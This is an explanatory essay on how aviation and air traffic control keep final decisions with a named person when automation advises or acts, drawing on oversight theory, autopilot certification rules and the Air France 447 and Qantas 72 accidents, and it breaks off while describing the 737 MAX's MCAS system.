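# Keeping the Final Decision with a Named Person When Automation Advises or Acts: Aviation and Air Traffic Control

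## What it means for a person to keep the final decision

Civil aviation divides decisions between air traffic controllers on the ground and pilots on board. Controllers keep aircraft apart by deciding their direction, height and order. They issue each decision as a clearance, an authorisation to proceed under stated conditions. Pilots decide how to fly the aircraft and whether it can safely follow the clearance. One of them, the pilot in command, has final authority over the flight, is responsible for its safety, and can refuse a clearance that would endanger it. Computers now propose headings, routes and descents to both controllers and pilots, and some computers also act. A person has final discretion over such a system if they can accept, refuse or reverse what it proposes or does, both in law and in practice.

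Suppose a controller is watching two aircraft at the same altitude whose paths will bring them too close in about eight minutes. Software calculates that turning one of them twenty degrees to the right would solve the problem, and shows her the new heading with a button marked "accept". Nothing goes to the aircraft until she presses it. This is advisory automation, which recommends a decision but cannot carry it out. Suppose instead that the software shows the heading with a button marked "veto" and a ten-second countdown, and at zero sends the instruction to the cockpit as a text message unless she vetoes it. This is limited-action automation, which carries out decisions itself within limits that somebody set beforehand, such as no turn of more than thirty degrees.

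The accept button and the countdown would usually produce the same turn within a few seconds of each other. They differ when the controller does nothing, perhaps because she is talking to another pilot, never saw the message, or can't decide. With the accept button, the aircraft then keeps flying towards the conflict, whereas with the countdown, the software turns it when time runs out. Which design is safer depends on how often the software is right and how much harm a wrong turn would do.

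### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles a person can have in a decision process. She is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default, but she has some way to prevent, change or override them. The test is whether the process would still produce decisions if she were removed. Someone whose sign-off is compulsory is therefore in the loop, however bored she is. A monitor who studies every decision and lets them all through is on the loop, because the same decisions would have gone out without her. Baum and Laux still think her monitoring has value, because she would have stopped a bad decision.

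A person's role depends on the process. In the example of a self-driving car, the driver has to confirm lane changes (a gate), can overrule the car's choice of route (a switch), and can do nothing about emergency braking, which is over before she could react. Similarly, in the countdown, the controller is only a switch for sending the message, but the pilot may still be a gate for the turn. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended keeping the pilot as a gate, so that a message affecting control of the aircraft would never load into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, unless the pilot actively chose to load it.

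A person can also exercise control before the system runs, by setting its limits, or afterwards, by reviewing its logs and adjusting it. Whoever chose the thirty-degree limit, for example, has some control over every turn the software makes. Baum and Laux count both kinds of control as being on the loop, but only a person watching live can change a decision as it is being made.

The older way to describe these arrangements is a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised it in 2000. The right-hand column below is an addition to the scale.

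| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action |
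| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | Action |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Action |

The accept button is at level 5 of the scale and the countdown is at level 6. Baum and Laux object that the scale makes this difference in kind look like a difference in degree, as just one of its nine steps. From level 7 up, the person learns of an action only after it has happened, if at all, so any correction can affect only what happens next.

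The National Research Council panel, which applied the scale to air traffic control, warned against reading the levels as a measurement. It also separated choosing an action from gathering information beforehand and carrying out the action afterwards, since a designer can automate any of these without the others. The panel wanted the limit on automating the choice to depend on risk. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results, so a computer can do it. An instruction to an aircraft is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. For tasks like that, the panel would go no further than level 4, at which the computer suggests a single action. Any higher level required a design that protected the controller's vigilance, skills and grasp of the traffic.

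The panel also advised that when the computer suggests one option, the controller should carry it out manually or speak it, because that would encourage her to review what it contained. Reading a heading aloud to a pilot and clicking "accept" both require the controller to act before the suggestion takes effect, but clicking is much easier to do without thinking.

### Where the loop came from

The phrase "in the loop" comes from control engineering. An autopilot senses the aircraft's height, compares it with the height the pilot selected, moves the controls and senses again. Engineers call this circuit a loop. In the decades after the Second World War, researchers who studied aiming, driving and flying treated the human operator as one more element in such a loop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest that Sheridan's diagram of a remotely operated machine, whose control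 loop includes a human supervisor, may be one of the earliest drawings of a person in the loop.

The term "on the loop" became more common later, with military automation. In its *UAS Flight Plan* (2009) for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force expected people to move increasingly from "in" to "on" the loop, where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions and keep the ability to override the system "instantaneously". It also forecast that by 2047 technology could cut the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting to micro- or nanoseconds. That is too fast for a person to veto an individual decision, though someone monitoring the system could still call off the rest of the mission.

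Wilson and colleagues think the "in the loop" metaphor is harmful. In everyday use, someone "in the loop" is kept informed and isn't expected to do much, whereas a person in a control loop is there to act. They also object that most decision software has no loop, since a program that scores loan applicants does not steer them and then measure them again. This second objection seems weaker in aviation, where a controller sees the result of her instruction as a changed track on the radar. But even there, the phrase doesn't specify what the person can see, when she can step in, or whether stepping in has any effect.

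Usage also varies. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply the term to any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including people whom Baum and Laux would put on the loop. They deliberately include people who cannot do the job, because lawmakers often put such people in that role. Baum and Laux's test distinguishes a gate from a switch, but it doesn't show whether the person acting as a gate can do the job well.

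### Authority, means, capacity and a record

A rule that "a human must approve", or that "the controller remains responsible", may mean any of four things. It may mean that the person has legal authority, so that law or procedure entitles them to refuse. It may mean that they have a technical means of override, a control that countermands or disconnects the system. It may mean that they have the practical capacity to decide, with the time, information and skill to tell a good proposal from a bad one before it takes effect. Or it may mean only that the decision is traceable, so that investigators can establish afterwards who made or allowed it, with what information and what power to change it. An arrangement often provides some of these without the others, although people who write rules tend to assume that they come together.

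A controller might have to click "approve" on every proposed heading during a rush, with a new proposal arriving every four seconds when reading one properly takes ten. She is entitled to refuse and has a button to do so, and the log records her name beside every turn. But she can properly read at most two proposals in five, so the rest go out on her authority without her judgement. Baum and Laux consider someone who rubber-stamps like this to be in the loop but not overseeing anything.

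Crootof and colleagues give a real example from cars, citing the US road safety regulator's finding that in sixteen crashes Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. The driver was then legally in charge of the car and had a steering wheel and brakes, but had no time to use them. The record that Autopilot was off at the moment of collision was accurate in a way, but it also needs to show when the driver got control back for a reader to see how little she could do. Crootof and colleagues add that liability law may encourage such late handovers, because they make it more likely that the driver will be blamed instead of the designer.

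A controller may also still be able to judge a decision after the system stops letting her change it. Suppose the countdown reaches zero and, one second later, she notices that the turn leads into a thunderstorm. She understands the situation, but the screen has no way to recall a message. She can still use the radio if voice channels remain available for unusual and urgent instructions, as the National Research Council panel wanted.

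The same panel discussed "free flight", a set of proposals that would let pilots choose their own paths and, in the bolder versions, keep themselves apart from other traffic. Pilots, controllers and airline operations staff would all have had some means of influencing a flight path, and the panel feared confusion about which of them had authority over it. It urged extreme caution before pilots took on more of the work of keeping aircraft apart.

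The countdown damages traceability most. A log can record who clicked "accept" and when, but there is no act to record when a turn goes out because nobody vetoed it. Even if the controller had full authority, a working veto button and plenty of time, nobody reading the log could tell whether she studied the heading and agreed with it, was looking at something else, or had just left her seat at the end of a shift.

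Baum and Laux reserve the term *human overseer* for someone who is "systematically prepared for" the role and in a position to consciously monitor operations and to intervene, where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. This definition covers means and capacity but not traceability, and they deliberately do not commit to a theory of responsibility. They also have no threshold for "substantially" because, as they acknowledge, no ground truth exists for "safe enough".

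They also hold that oversight is always a switch's job, never a gate's, and read the EU AI Act's demand for effective oversight in that light. They argue that a controller who reviews each suggestion has two roles, as a working part of the process and as its supervisor. The first can undermine the second, because a person who has to keep the traffic moving has reasons to accept suggestions without checking them carefully. They suggest having somebody else supervise overall patterns, or designing the display to highlight disagreements between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark. The claim about switches is partly a matter of definition, since a controller who reads each suggestion carefully and rejects the bad ones surely oversees the software in the ordinary sense, but the conflict between her roles is real under either definition.

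### Why keep a person in charge at all

People can cope with events that nobody planned for. The National Research Council panel cited a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control centre with a backhoe, and doubted that any reliability analyst could have predicted it. The panel thought that controllers could clearly outperform automation on problems that require creativity or knowledge from distant fields, if they had accurate information that stayed in view. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, similarly argues that present-day AI will not manage many complex or unfamiliar situations alone in the foreseeable future, so humans must keep the final decision in many applications. This argument depends on a forecast, and it will no longer hold if AI becomes good enough at handling unfamiliar situations. But the person best able to solve an unfamiliar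 problem may be slow to notice it. Monitoring for unexpected, rare events comes first on the panel's list of controllers' weaknesses, and experiments on monitoring support this.

Accountability is a reason to leave the final decision with a person even when software is more capable, because a controller can explain herself to an inquiry and lose her licence, and software can do neither. Crootof and colleagues list accountability among nine roles a human may fill, including correcting errors, making the system more resilient, justifying its decisions and slowing it down, and they warn that some of these roles conflict. A person whose role is to slow the system down will get in the way when there are only ten seconds to act. The argument from accountability also fails when the person has no capacity to judge. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often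 fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against making the human a scapegoat.

Public consent also matters, because passengers board on the understanding that licensed people are in charge. An airline or a state that changed this without telling them would take away something they had relied on. But a label alone can win this consent. Wilson and colleagues describe how writers and promoters use "human in the loop" to make a system look its best when nobody has shown that the human makes a difference. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

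But the person may be slower than the machine, or simply worse. Suppose the software proposes a thousand turns, of which ten are bad, and the controller vetoes six of the bad ones and twenty of the good ones. Most of her vetoes are mistakes, but she may still be well worth having if a needless veto adds a minute of work and a bad turn could cause a collision. If needless vetoes are also dangerous, because the aircraft are already close and somebody has to act now, she can do more harm than good. So her overall accuracy matters less than what happens when she and the software disagree.

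A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI was already better than the humans. This is a demanding comparison, since a team can fall short of the better partner and still beat the person working alone, but it does count against the hope that adding a human to a good machine gives the best of both. Crootof and colleagues call that hope the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The National Research Council panel came close to this trap when it advised designers to automate around human weaknesses and strengths, though it also insisted on simulations with real operators and a gradual introduction, which are the obvious ways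 to test whether a particular pairing works.

European planners have partly accepted the case for letting automation decide. The *A.3. Automation roadmap* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, aims for automation that handles situations at least as well as it would with a human involved, up to and including full decision-making and action. In the roadmap, a human "director" improves on the computer's solution where necessary and has the final say. A "supervisor", one level up, decides which tasks and situations to leave to the automation and which to keep, but no longer decides each aircraft's heading.

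## The captain and the autopilot

Airline captains already do much of the work that the SESAR roadmap plans for its "supervisor". For most of a long flight, an autopilot moves the controls while the pilots choose its targets and watch what it does. The law still makes one of those pilots, the captain, responsible for the whole flight, and aircraft certification rules are supposed to ensure that the captain can take back control from the autopilot.

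### One person per flight

Under the main American rule, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of federal regulations), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. If an emergency in flight requires immediate action, they may deviate from any of the general flying rules in the same part of the regulations, but only as far as the emergency requires. They must then send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asks for one. A captain with smoke in the cabin can therefore descend without waiting for a clearance and justify it later, but can't use the smoke to excuse a breach that didn't help get the aircraft down.

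The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, has matching text. Its *Rules of the Air* (2024) gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and allows departures from the rules when they are "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". It also makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", which applies whether the copilot or the autopilot is flying.

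A pilot must be designated to command a flight. Under section 1.1 of the US regulations, in the eCFR, a pilot in command must be a person with the last word on the flight and responsibility for its safety. Somebody must have given them the role before take-off or in the air, and they must hold the right ratings for the aircraft. Under ICAO's definition, the operator makes the designation or, in private flying, the owner does. Captains can let a copilot fly, but the eCFR's *§ 121.545 Manipulation of controls* bars them from letting unqualified people do so. They cannot hand command to an autopilot, because it is not a person under section 1.1 and holds no ratings.

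AOPA's *Who's the Boss*, a guide from the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that command can pass from one pilot to another in flight only if the first gives it up and the second accepts it. Sitting in the left-hand seat or holding the better licence does not settle who is in command. Two pilots may sometimes both log the same hour as pilot in command, but AOPA treats this as bookkeeping because only one of them can hold the authority. The guide adds that a pilot who refuses a controller's instruction has to tell the controller. Saying "unable to comply" takes about three seconds, but flying and navigating the aircraft come first.

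An airline captain shares one decision, whether to depart, with a dispatcher on the ground. Under section 121.533 of the FAA rules for domestic airlines, the two are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight, so it departs only if both agree. The dispatcher then follows the flight's progress, passes on safety information, and must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely. The dispatcher keeps that duty while the flight is in the air, but the captain commands the aircraft and its crew.

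On charter flights, a director of operations takes the dispatcher's place. The director may delegate the tasks of starting, diverting or ending a flight, but not the responsibility for them. Captains keep responsibility in much the same way when they engage an autopilot, but they can't question it about what it did.

### Advising and acting

Most airliners have a flight director and an autopilot, which work from the same targets. The flight director draws cues, often a pair of crossbars, on the pilot's main display to show how far to raise or lower the nose and how far to bank. It is advisory automation, because its cues take effect only if the pilot moves the controls to match them. The autopilot moves the control surfaces itself, and the autothrust sets the engines. Both are limited-action automation that holds the height, heading or speed the pilot has set.

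Regulators certify all of this together as a "flight guidance system". The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which advises manufacturers on how to comply with the rule, states that the purpose of such a system is to assist the crew with basic control and short-term guidance. The advice isn't binding, so a manufacturer may show compliance in another way.

The rule is section 25.1329 of the US regulations for large aircraft. Its European counterpart, CS 25.1329, covers the same subjects because regulators worked on the two together. The FAA commissioned a common text in *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System Requirements Harmonization and Technology Update* (1997), and its *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) made the result US law for new designs and significant changes to old ones. The trade publication AIN reported in *FAA issues revised autopilot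 standards* (2006) that the revision added requirements on override, speed protection and cockpit displays, and moved the US closer to existing European practice.

### What the autopilot rule requires

Paragraph (a) of eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires each pilot to have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, such as a sidestick, and another for the autothrust on the thrust levers. The FAA guidance adds that pilots should be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without changing their grip. Paragraph (b) requires the manufacturer to assess what would happen if the button failed. If that assessment shows a need for a second method, turning the main engagement switch to "off" is acceptable, but pulling a circuit breaker is not.

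Pilots may also push against the autopilot without disconnecting it first, perhaps to avoid another aircraft. Under paragraph (l), this must not create a hazard. The guidance recommends that the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applies significant force, but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into a seat. On some aircraft types, 25 pounds has counted as significant force outside the approach. For approach and landing, the FAA has accepted higher thresholds on some aircraft to avoid nuisance disconnections.

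A steady push below the threshold is more of a problem. Aircraft have a trim system, which holds the nose up or down so that the pilot needn't keep pulling or pushing. If the automatic trim works against the pilot's push, the two forces may roughly cancel out, and the aircraft can pitch violently when the autopilot disconnects. Under the guidance, this should not happen. Paragraph (m) applies similar principles to the engines, so that a pilot can move the thrust levers against the autothrust without excessive force.

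For small aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 23.1329 Automatic pilot system* (2010) let the designer choose between an autopilot that pilots could quickly disconnect and one that a single pilot could overpower. An airliner must have a disconnect button, and it must also be safe for a pilot to push against the autopilot on the controls.

Paragraphs (c), (d), (e) and (n) limit the jolt when control changes hands. The rule calls this jolt a "transient", a disturbance that neither the crew's inputs nor the weather accounts for. Engaging the autopilot, or disengaging it in normal conditions, may cause only a minor transient, which the crew can handle well within their abilities. In rare conditions or after a failure, disengagement may cause a significant transient, which can include non-fatal injuries on board, but recovering from it must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.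 The rule therefore allows the roughest handovers when pilots already have another problem. This is probably unavoidable, since no designer can guarantee a smooth handover from a failing system, but it means the protection depends heavily on what counts as unexceptional skill.

The guidance calls for an alert, named "bark before bite", to reduce the surprise. An autopilot can hold an aircraft level against uneven ice or a fuel imbalance until it reaches the limit of its control authority. When it then disengages, the aircraft rolls or pitches before the pilot knows anything is wrong. The FAA knew of in-service cases that had ended in loss of control, and it wants crews warned early enough to have their hands on the controls when the autopilot disengages.

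Paragraph (g) forbids hazardous loads and hazardous deviations from the flight path, even after a malfunction, but it assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". Paragraph (h) requires protection against unsafe speeds.

The other paragraphs concern what the pilots can know. Under (f), knobs must have clear markings if pilots could otherwise turn the wrong one or turn it the wrong way. Under (i), the display must show the current mode, any mode that is armed (ready to take over when some condition is met), and any change the system makes by itself. The position of a switch does not count as a mode display. The FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) had already excluded it for autopilots coupled to navigation equipment, because a switch shows what the pilot selected and the system may have changed mode since. A busy crew may miss even a proper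 mode display, so the later guidance calls for an alert where missing it would be dangerous. Paragraph (j) requires a warning in light and sound, distinct from every other cockpit warning, whenever the autopilot disconnects. Paragraph (k) requires a caution, which is a lesser alert, when the autothrust disconnects.

Section 25.1302, which the FAA added in 2013 after Europe had adopted an equivalent, extends this thinking to all the equipment pilots use from their seats. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage the errors a manufacturer can reasonably expect them to make with it. For example, a pilot who dials in the wrong altitude should be able to notice and correct the mistake. The requirement on errors does not cover lapses of skill in flying by hand, which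 regulators left to training.

### An approach on autopilot

In this example of an ordinary landing, the copilot is flying and the captain, who is the pilot in command, is monitoring. Two radio beams guide the aircraft to the runway, one for direction and one for height. The times in the last column are based on a speed of 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope, at which the aircraft descends about twelve feet per second.

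| Step | Who selects | Who monitors | What the crew can override | How much time they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the beams | The copilot sets the controller's heading | The captain compares it with the clearance | The heading, with the same knob, or the autopilot, with the button | Usually minutes |
| Arm the approach mode | The copilot presses a button | The captain checks that the display shows it as armed | The selection, before it has any effect | Until the aircraft meets a beam |
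| Capture the beams | Nobody; the armed mode becomes active | Both pilots watch the mode display | The autopilot, by button or force | About 160 seconds to the runway from 2,000 feet |
| Descend | The copilot has already set the speed | Both pilots watch path, speed and modes | The autopilot as before, and the thrust levers with one hand | About 80 seconds from 1,000 feet |
| Land by hand or climb away | The copilot, unless the captain orders otherwise | The captain | The landing itself, by climbing away | About 16 seconds from 200 feet |

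The pilots start as gates but become switches at the third step, because once they have armed the mode, the autopilot starts following the beam without further approval. If they miss the change on the display, or the change never comes, the aircraft may continue in a direction or at a height neither pilot intended. The FAA guidance suggests boxing or flashing the new mode for a short period, perhaps ten seconds. Under the guidance, the crew must also learn immediately if the approach mode is lost, either because the autopilot disconnects or, if it stays on in another mode, through a separate warning.

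Pressing the button takes only a moment at any step, but working out that something is wrong takes longer, and there is less time to do it as the aircraft descends. The captain in this example is responsible for every step in the table, even if they never touch a control.

### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The A330 predates the 2006 and 2013 rules, but it already had the disconnect button, the mode display and a loud disconnection warning. The following account comes from the July 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau.

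At about two in the morning the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit, with the one in the right-hand seat flying. Ten minutes later, over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The measured speeds no longer matched. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. The copilot who was flying said, "I have the controls."

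The aircraft started to roll. He corrected with large side-to-side movements while pulling the nose up, to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The other copilot noticed that they had lost the speed indications, read out some system messages in no particular order, then saw the climb and asked him several times to go down. He lowered the nose somewhat, but they kept climbing. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again, after 29 seconds of error.

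At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by pushing the nose down. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The tail's trim surface moved to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. At 2:11:37 the copilot on the left announced that he was taking the controls, and the other copilot took them back almost at once without saying so.

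The captain came back about five seconds later. By then the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up, and the stall warning had just stopped, because at very low measured speeds the computers reject the data that trigger it. When the flying pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the data became valid and the warning came back. The recording ended at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone on board died in the crash.

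The pilots had the authority and the means to save the flight. The control surfaces moved as they commanded throughout, and no computer overrode their commands. But the pilots did not understand what was happening, and they soon lost control. The BEA found that the aircraft left the range in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

The disconnection warning met what paragraph (j) now requires, since both pilots noticed it and one took over immediately. But it indicated only that the autopilot had disconnected. Several systems had detected the problem with the speed readings, but each reported only the effects on itself, so the crew received a string of messages that didn't identify their common cause. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have made the pilot flying more afraid of going too fast. Another alert, triggered when the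 aircraft left its selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. "Bark before bite" would have helped little here, because only about a second passed between the first disturbance in the speed readings and the disconnection.

The flight director may have made things worse. Its crossbars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then returned automatically several times in different modes. Just before the long stall warning, they reappeared with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thought they had probably influenced the flying pilot, who could have taken them for a way to hold his cruising altitude, but it could not be sure he followed them. Pilots are presumably most likely to follow such guidance when nothing else makes sense to them. The procedure for unreliable airspeed called for turning the flight director off, but nobody started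 it.

Evidence from other flights suggests that the two pilots' failure is only part of the explanation. The BEA did call their inputs abrupt and excessive. Its investigators could explain the first pull on the stick as a startled reaction, but could only list possible reasons why it continued. When the bureau studied earlier losses of airspeed in cruise, however, it found that crews generally did not apply the emergency manoeuvre, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. The two copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in the simulator a few months before, but with different symptoms, and they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

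The bureau's broader conclusion was about the safety model behind the design, which assumed that a crew could steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault quickly and so find the right procedure. If surprise leaves a crew unable to steady the aircraft, they can't diagnose the fault either, and every planned defence fails together. The phrase "reasonable period of time" in paragraph (g) of the autopilot rule reflects a milder version of the same assumption. The automation handed control to two pilots who, for the next minute, were worse placed to fly than they had been at any time that night. There is a case for asking why it handed over at all, because the unreliable-airspeed procedure consists largely of holding a suitable nose angle and thrust, which a computer could in principle do without an airspeed reading.

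### Who was in command that night

The captain had left the cockpit without formally naming his deputy. The BEA concluded that he had implicitly chosen the copilot who was flying, who had 2,936 flying hours. The other copilot had 6,547 and also held a management post in the airline's operations centre. After the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot gradually took the lead, though nobody transferred command to him. He had trouble following what the flying pilot was doing, because pilots cannot easily see each other's sidestick movements on an Airbus.

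ICAO holds the captain responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain can sleep on a long flight and still answer for it. But that wording doesn't specify who settles a disagreement in the cockpit while the captain is asleep. The investigators found no gap in the handover briefing that would have changed what followed if corrected. They did find that the vagueness about roles weakened the crew, and that no rules required training for two copilots working without their captain.

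### What changed afterwards

The BEA asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require pilots to practise handling stalls by hand regularly, including at high altitude, and to set stricter criteria for relief captains. It wanted training scenarios that surprise pilots, because crews knew the existing exercises well enough to expect the failures. It asked EASA and the FAA to consider a cockpit indicator showing the angle at which the wings meet the air. It also asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for when the computers detect a fault such as inconsistent speeds, and to review the stall warning, which falls silent at very low speeds.

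Two of the recommendations dealt with the flight director. One was to review whether the crossbars, which display its advice, should return after a failure only once the crew re-engages them. The A330's autopilot already worked this way, but the crossbars came back on their own. The other recommendation was to make the crossbars disappear, or show suitable orders, during a stall warning.

Training rules changed, partly because of this accident. The US Congress ordered stall and upset training in 2010, after a turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo in February 2009. The resulting FAA rule, section 121.423, has required airlines since March 2019 to give pilots "extended envelope training" in a simulator. This includes flying by hand at low speed and without reliable airspeed readings. It also includes recovering from a full stall, whereas earlier training usually stopped before the aircraft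 fully stalled. European airlines began adding upset prevention and recovery to their recurrent training in 2016. Since December 2019, new European airline pilots have also had to take an advanced course that includes at least three hours of instruction in a real aeroplane.

Whether pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights depends more on airline policy. A 2022 FAA advisory circular on flightpath management encourages airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to do so, because skills can fade when the autopilot does most of the flying. Like the guidance on autopilots, the circular is advice, so an airline can lawfully do less.

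## Flight-control computers that can act against the pilot

Disconnecting the autopilot leaves other computers connected to the flight controls. On a fly-by-wire airliner such as the A330, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move the control surfaces. These computers can also block the pilot's commands or make movements the pilot didn't command. The Boeing 737 is an older design in which cables and hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the main surfaces, but a computer can still move part of the tail without a command from the pilot.

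### Hard limits and soft limits

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. The wings stall if the angle at which they meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The load from pulling up too hard at high speed can bend or break the structure. Envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft within the envelope.

Airbus gives its fly-by-wire airliners hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation. If the pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft stops banking at 67 degrees. If the pilot holds it fully back, the computers stop the nose from rising more than about 30 degrees, cap the load at 2.5 times gravity, and keep the angle of attack just short of a stall. Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777. Past about 35 degrees of bank, the computers push the control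 wheel back towards level, and near a stall the control column becomes much heavier to pull. A pilot who uses enough force can exceed either limit. The 777 also has a switch that disconnects the primary flight computers.

The argument for hard limits is that they let a pilot react quickly without being precise. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb the wings can give. With soft limits, the pilot has to find the limit by feel and, if frightened, may well exceed it. Air France 447 could stall because its computers had already dropped their stall protection.

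The argument for soft limits is that no designer can foresee every emergency. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific, fell about 30,000 feet, and pulled out at roughly five times gravity. The load permanently bent the wings, but everyone survived. With a hard limit of 2.5 times gravity, the aircraft might have hit the sea. Defenders of hard limits can reply that a limit on bank angle would probably have prevented the roll that began the fall.

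Whether a pilot under hard limits still has final authority depends on whether the protection is blocking a command or issuing one. A limit that only blocks commands is much like the limit on engine power, which nobody thinks makes a captain less in command. But the same software also pushes the nose down when the measured angle of attack is too high, and the pilot cannot override it with the stick. This hardly matters if the measurement is right, since the pilot wouldn't want to stall either. If the measurement is wrong, the pilot has lost the final say over the aircraft's path until somebody turns the protection off.

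Airbus pilots can turn off the protection that overrides their inputs, but only indirectly, by switching off enough air-data units that the flight-control computers fall back to a mode with fewer protections. In December 2014, after frozen sensors had caused an unwanted descent in an A321, EASA told crews of that aircraft family to respond to such a descent by switching off two of the three units. An A330 crew that faced a similar problem six years earlier had no such instruction.

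### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces what followed to one of the aircraft's three air data units. At 12:40 local time, this unit began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, to other systems. Its processor had probably labelled the value of one measurement as another, so that, for example, an altitude figure would be marked "angle of attack". The autopilot disconnected, and the crew began to receive warnings, most of them spurious.

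Two minutes later the flight-control computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet. At 12:45 the computers pitched the nose down again, less violently, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

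The A330 has three sources of angle of attack so that the computers can detect a bad one. The computers normally averaged the first two. If either differed greatly from the other values, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well against a single spike, but not against several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because a later spike could get through as the stored value expired.

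The pilots had little chance to stop either dive, since each was an abrupt response to data they couldn't see. Shutting down the faulty unit would have ended the spikes, but the unit marked its false air data as valid, there was no relevant fault message, and Airbus had no procedure for this failure until afterwards. The crew climbed back to 37,000 feet, worked through the messages and asked to divert to Learmonth, in Western Australia. When they learned of the serious injuries, they declared an emergency. They landed fifty minutes after the first dive. The ATSB judged their responses timely and appropriate.

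The bureau also found that the design had met the certification standard. It classed the event as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", and knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That is a good record for a protection that presumably prevents some stalls, and Airbus has since redesigned the software. But peer reviews, safety assessments and simulations had all missed the flaw, and the people on board depended on a filter that no pilot could check in flight.

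### How MCAS worked

The two deadliest failures in which a system acted against its crew happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, even though the aircraft had no hard limits and its pilots had several ways to overrule its computers.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the MAX's larger engines and reshaped engine housings tended to push the nose further up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was limited-action automation that brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

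Pilots normally trim the aircraft by setting the stabiliser with thumb switches on the control wheel. A scale in the cockpit shows the stabiliser's position, from 0 units (fully nose-down) to about 17. MCAS could move the stabiliser only if the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The MAX had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

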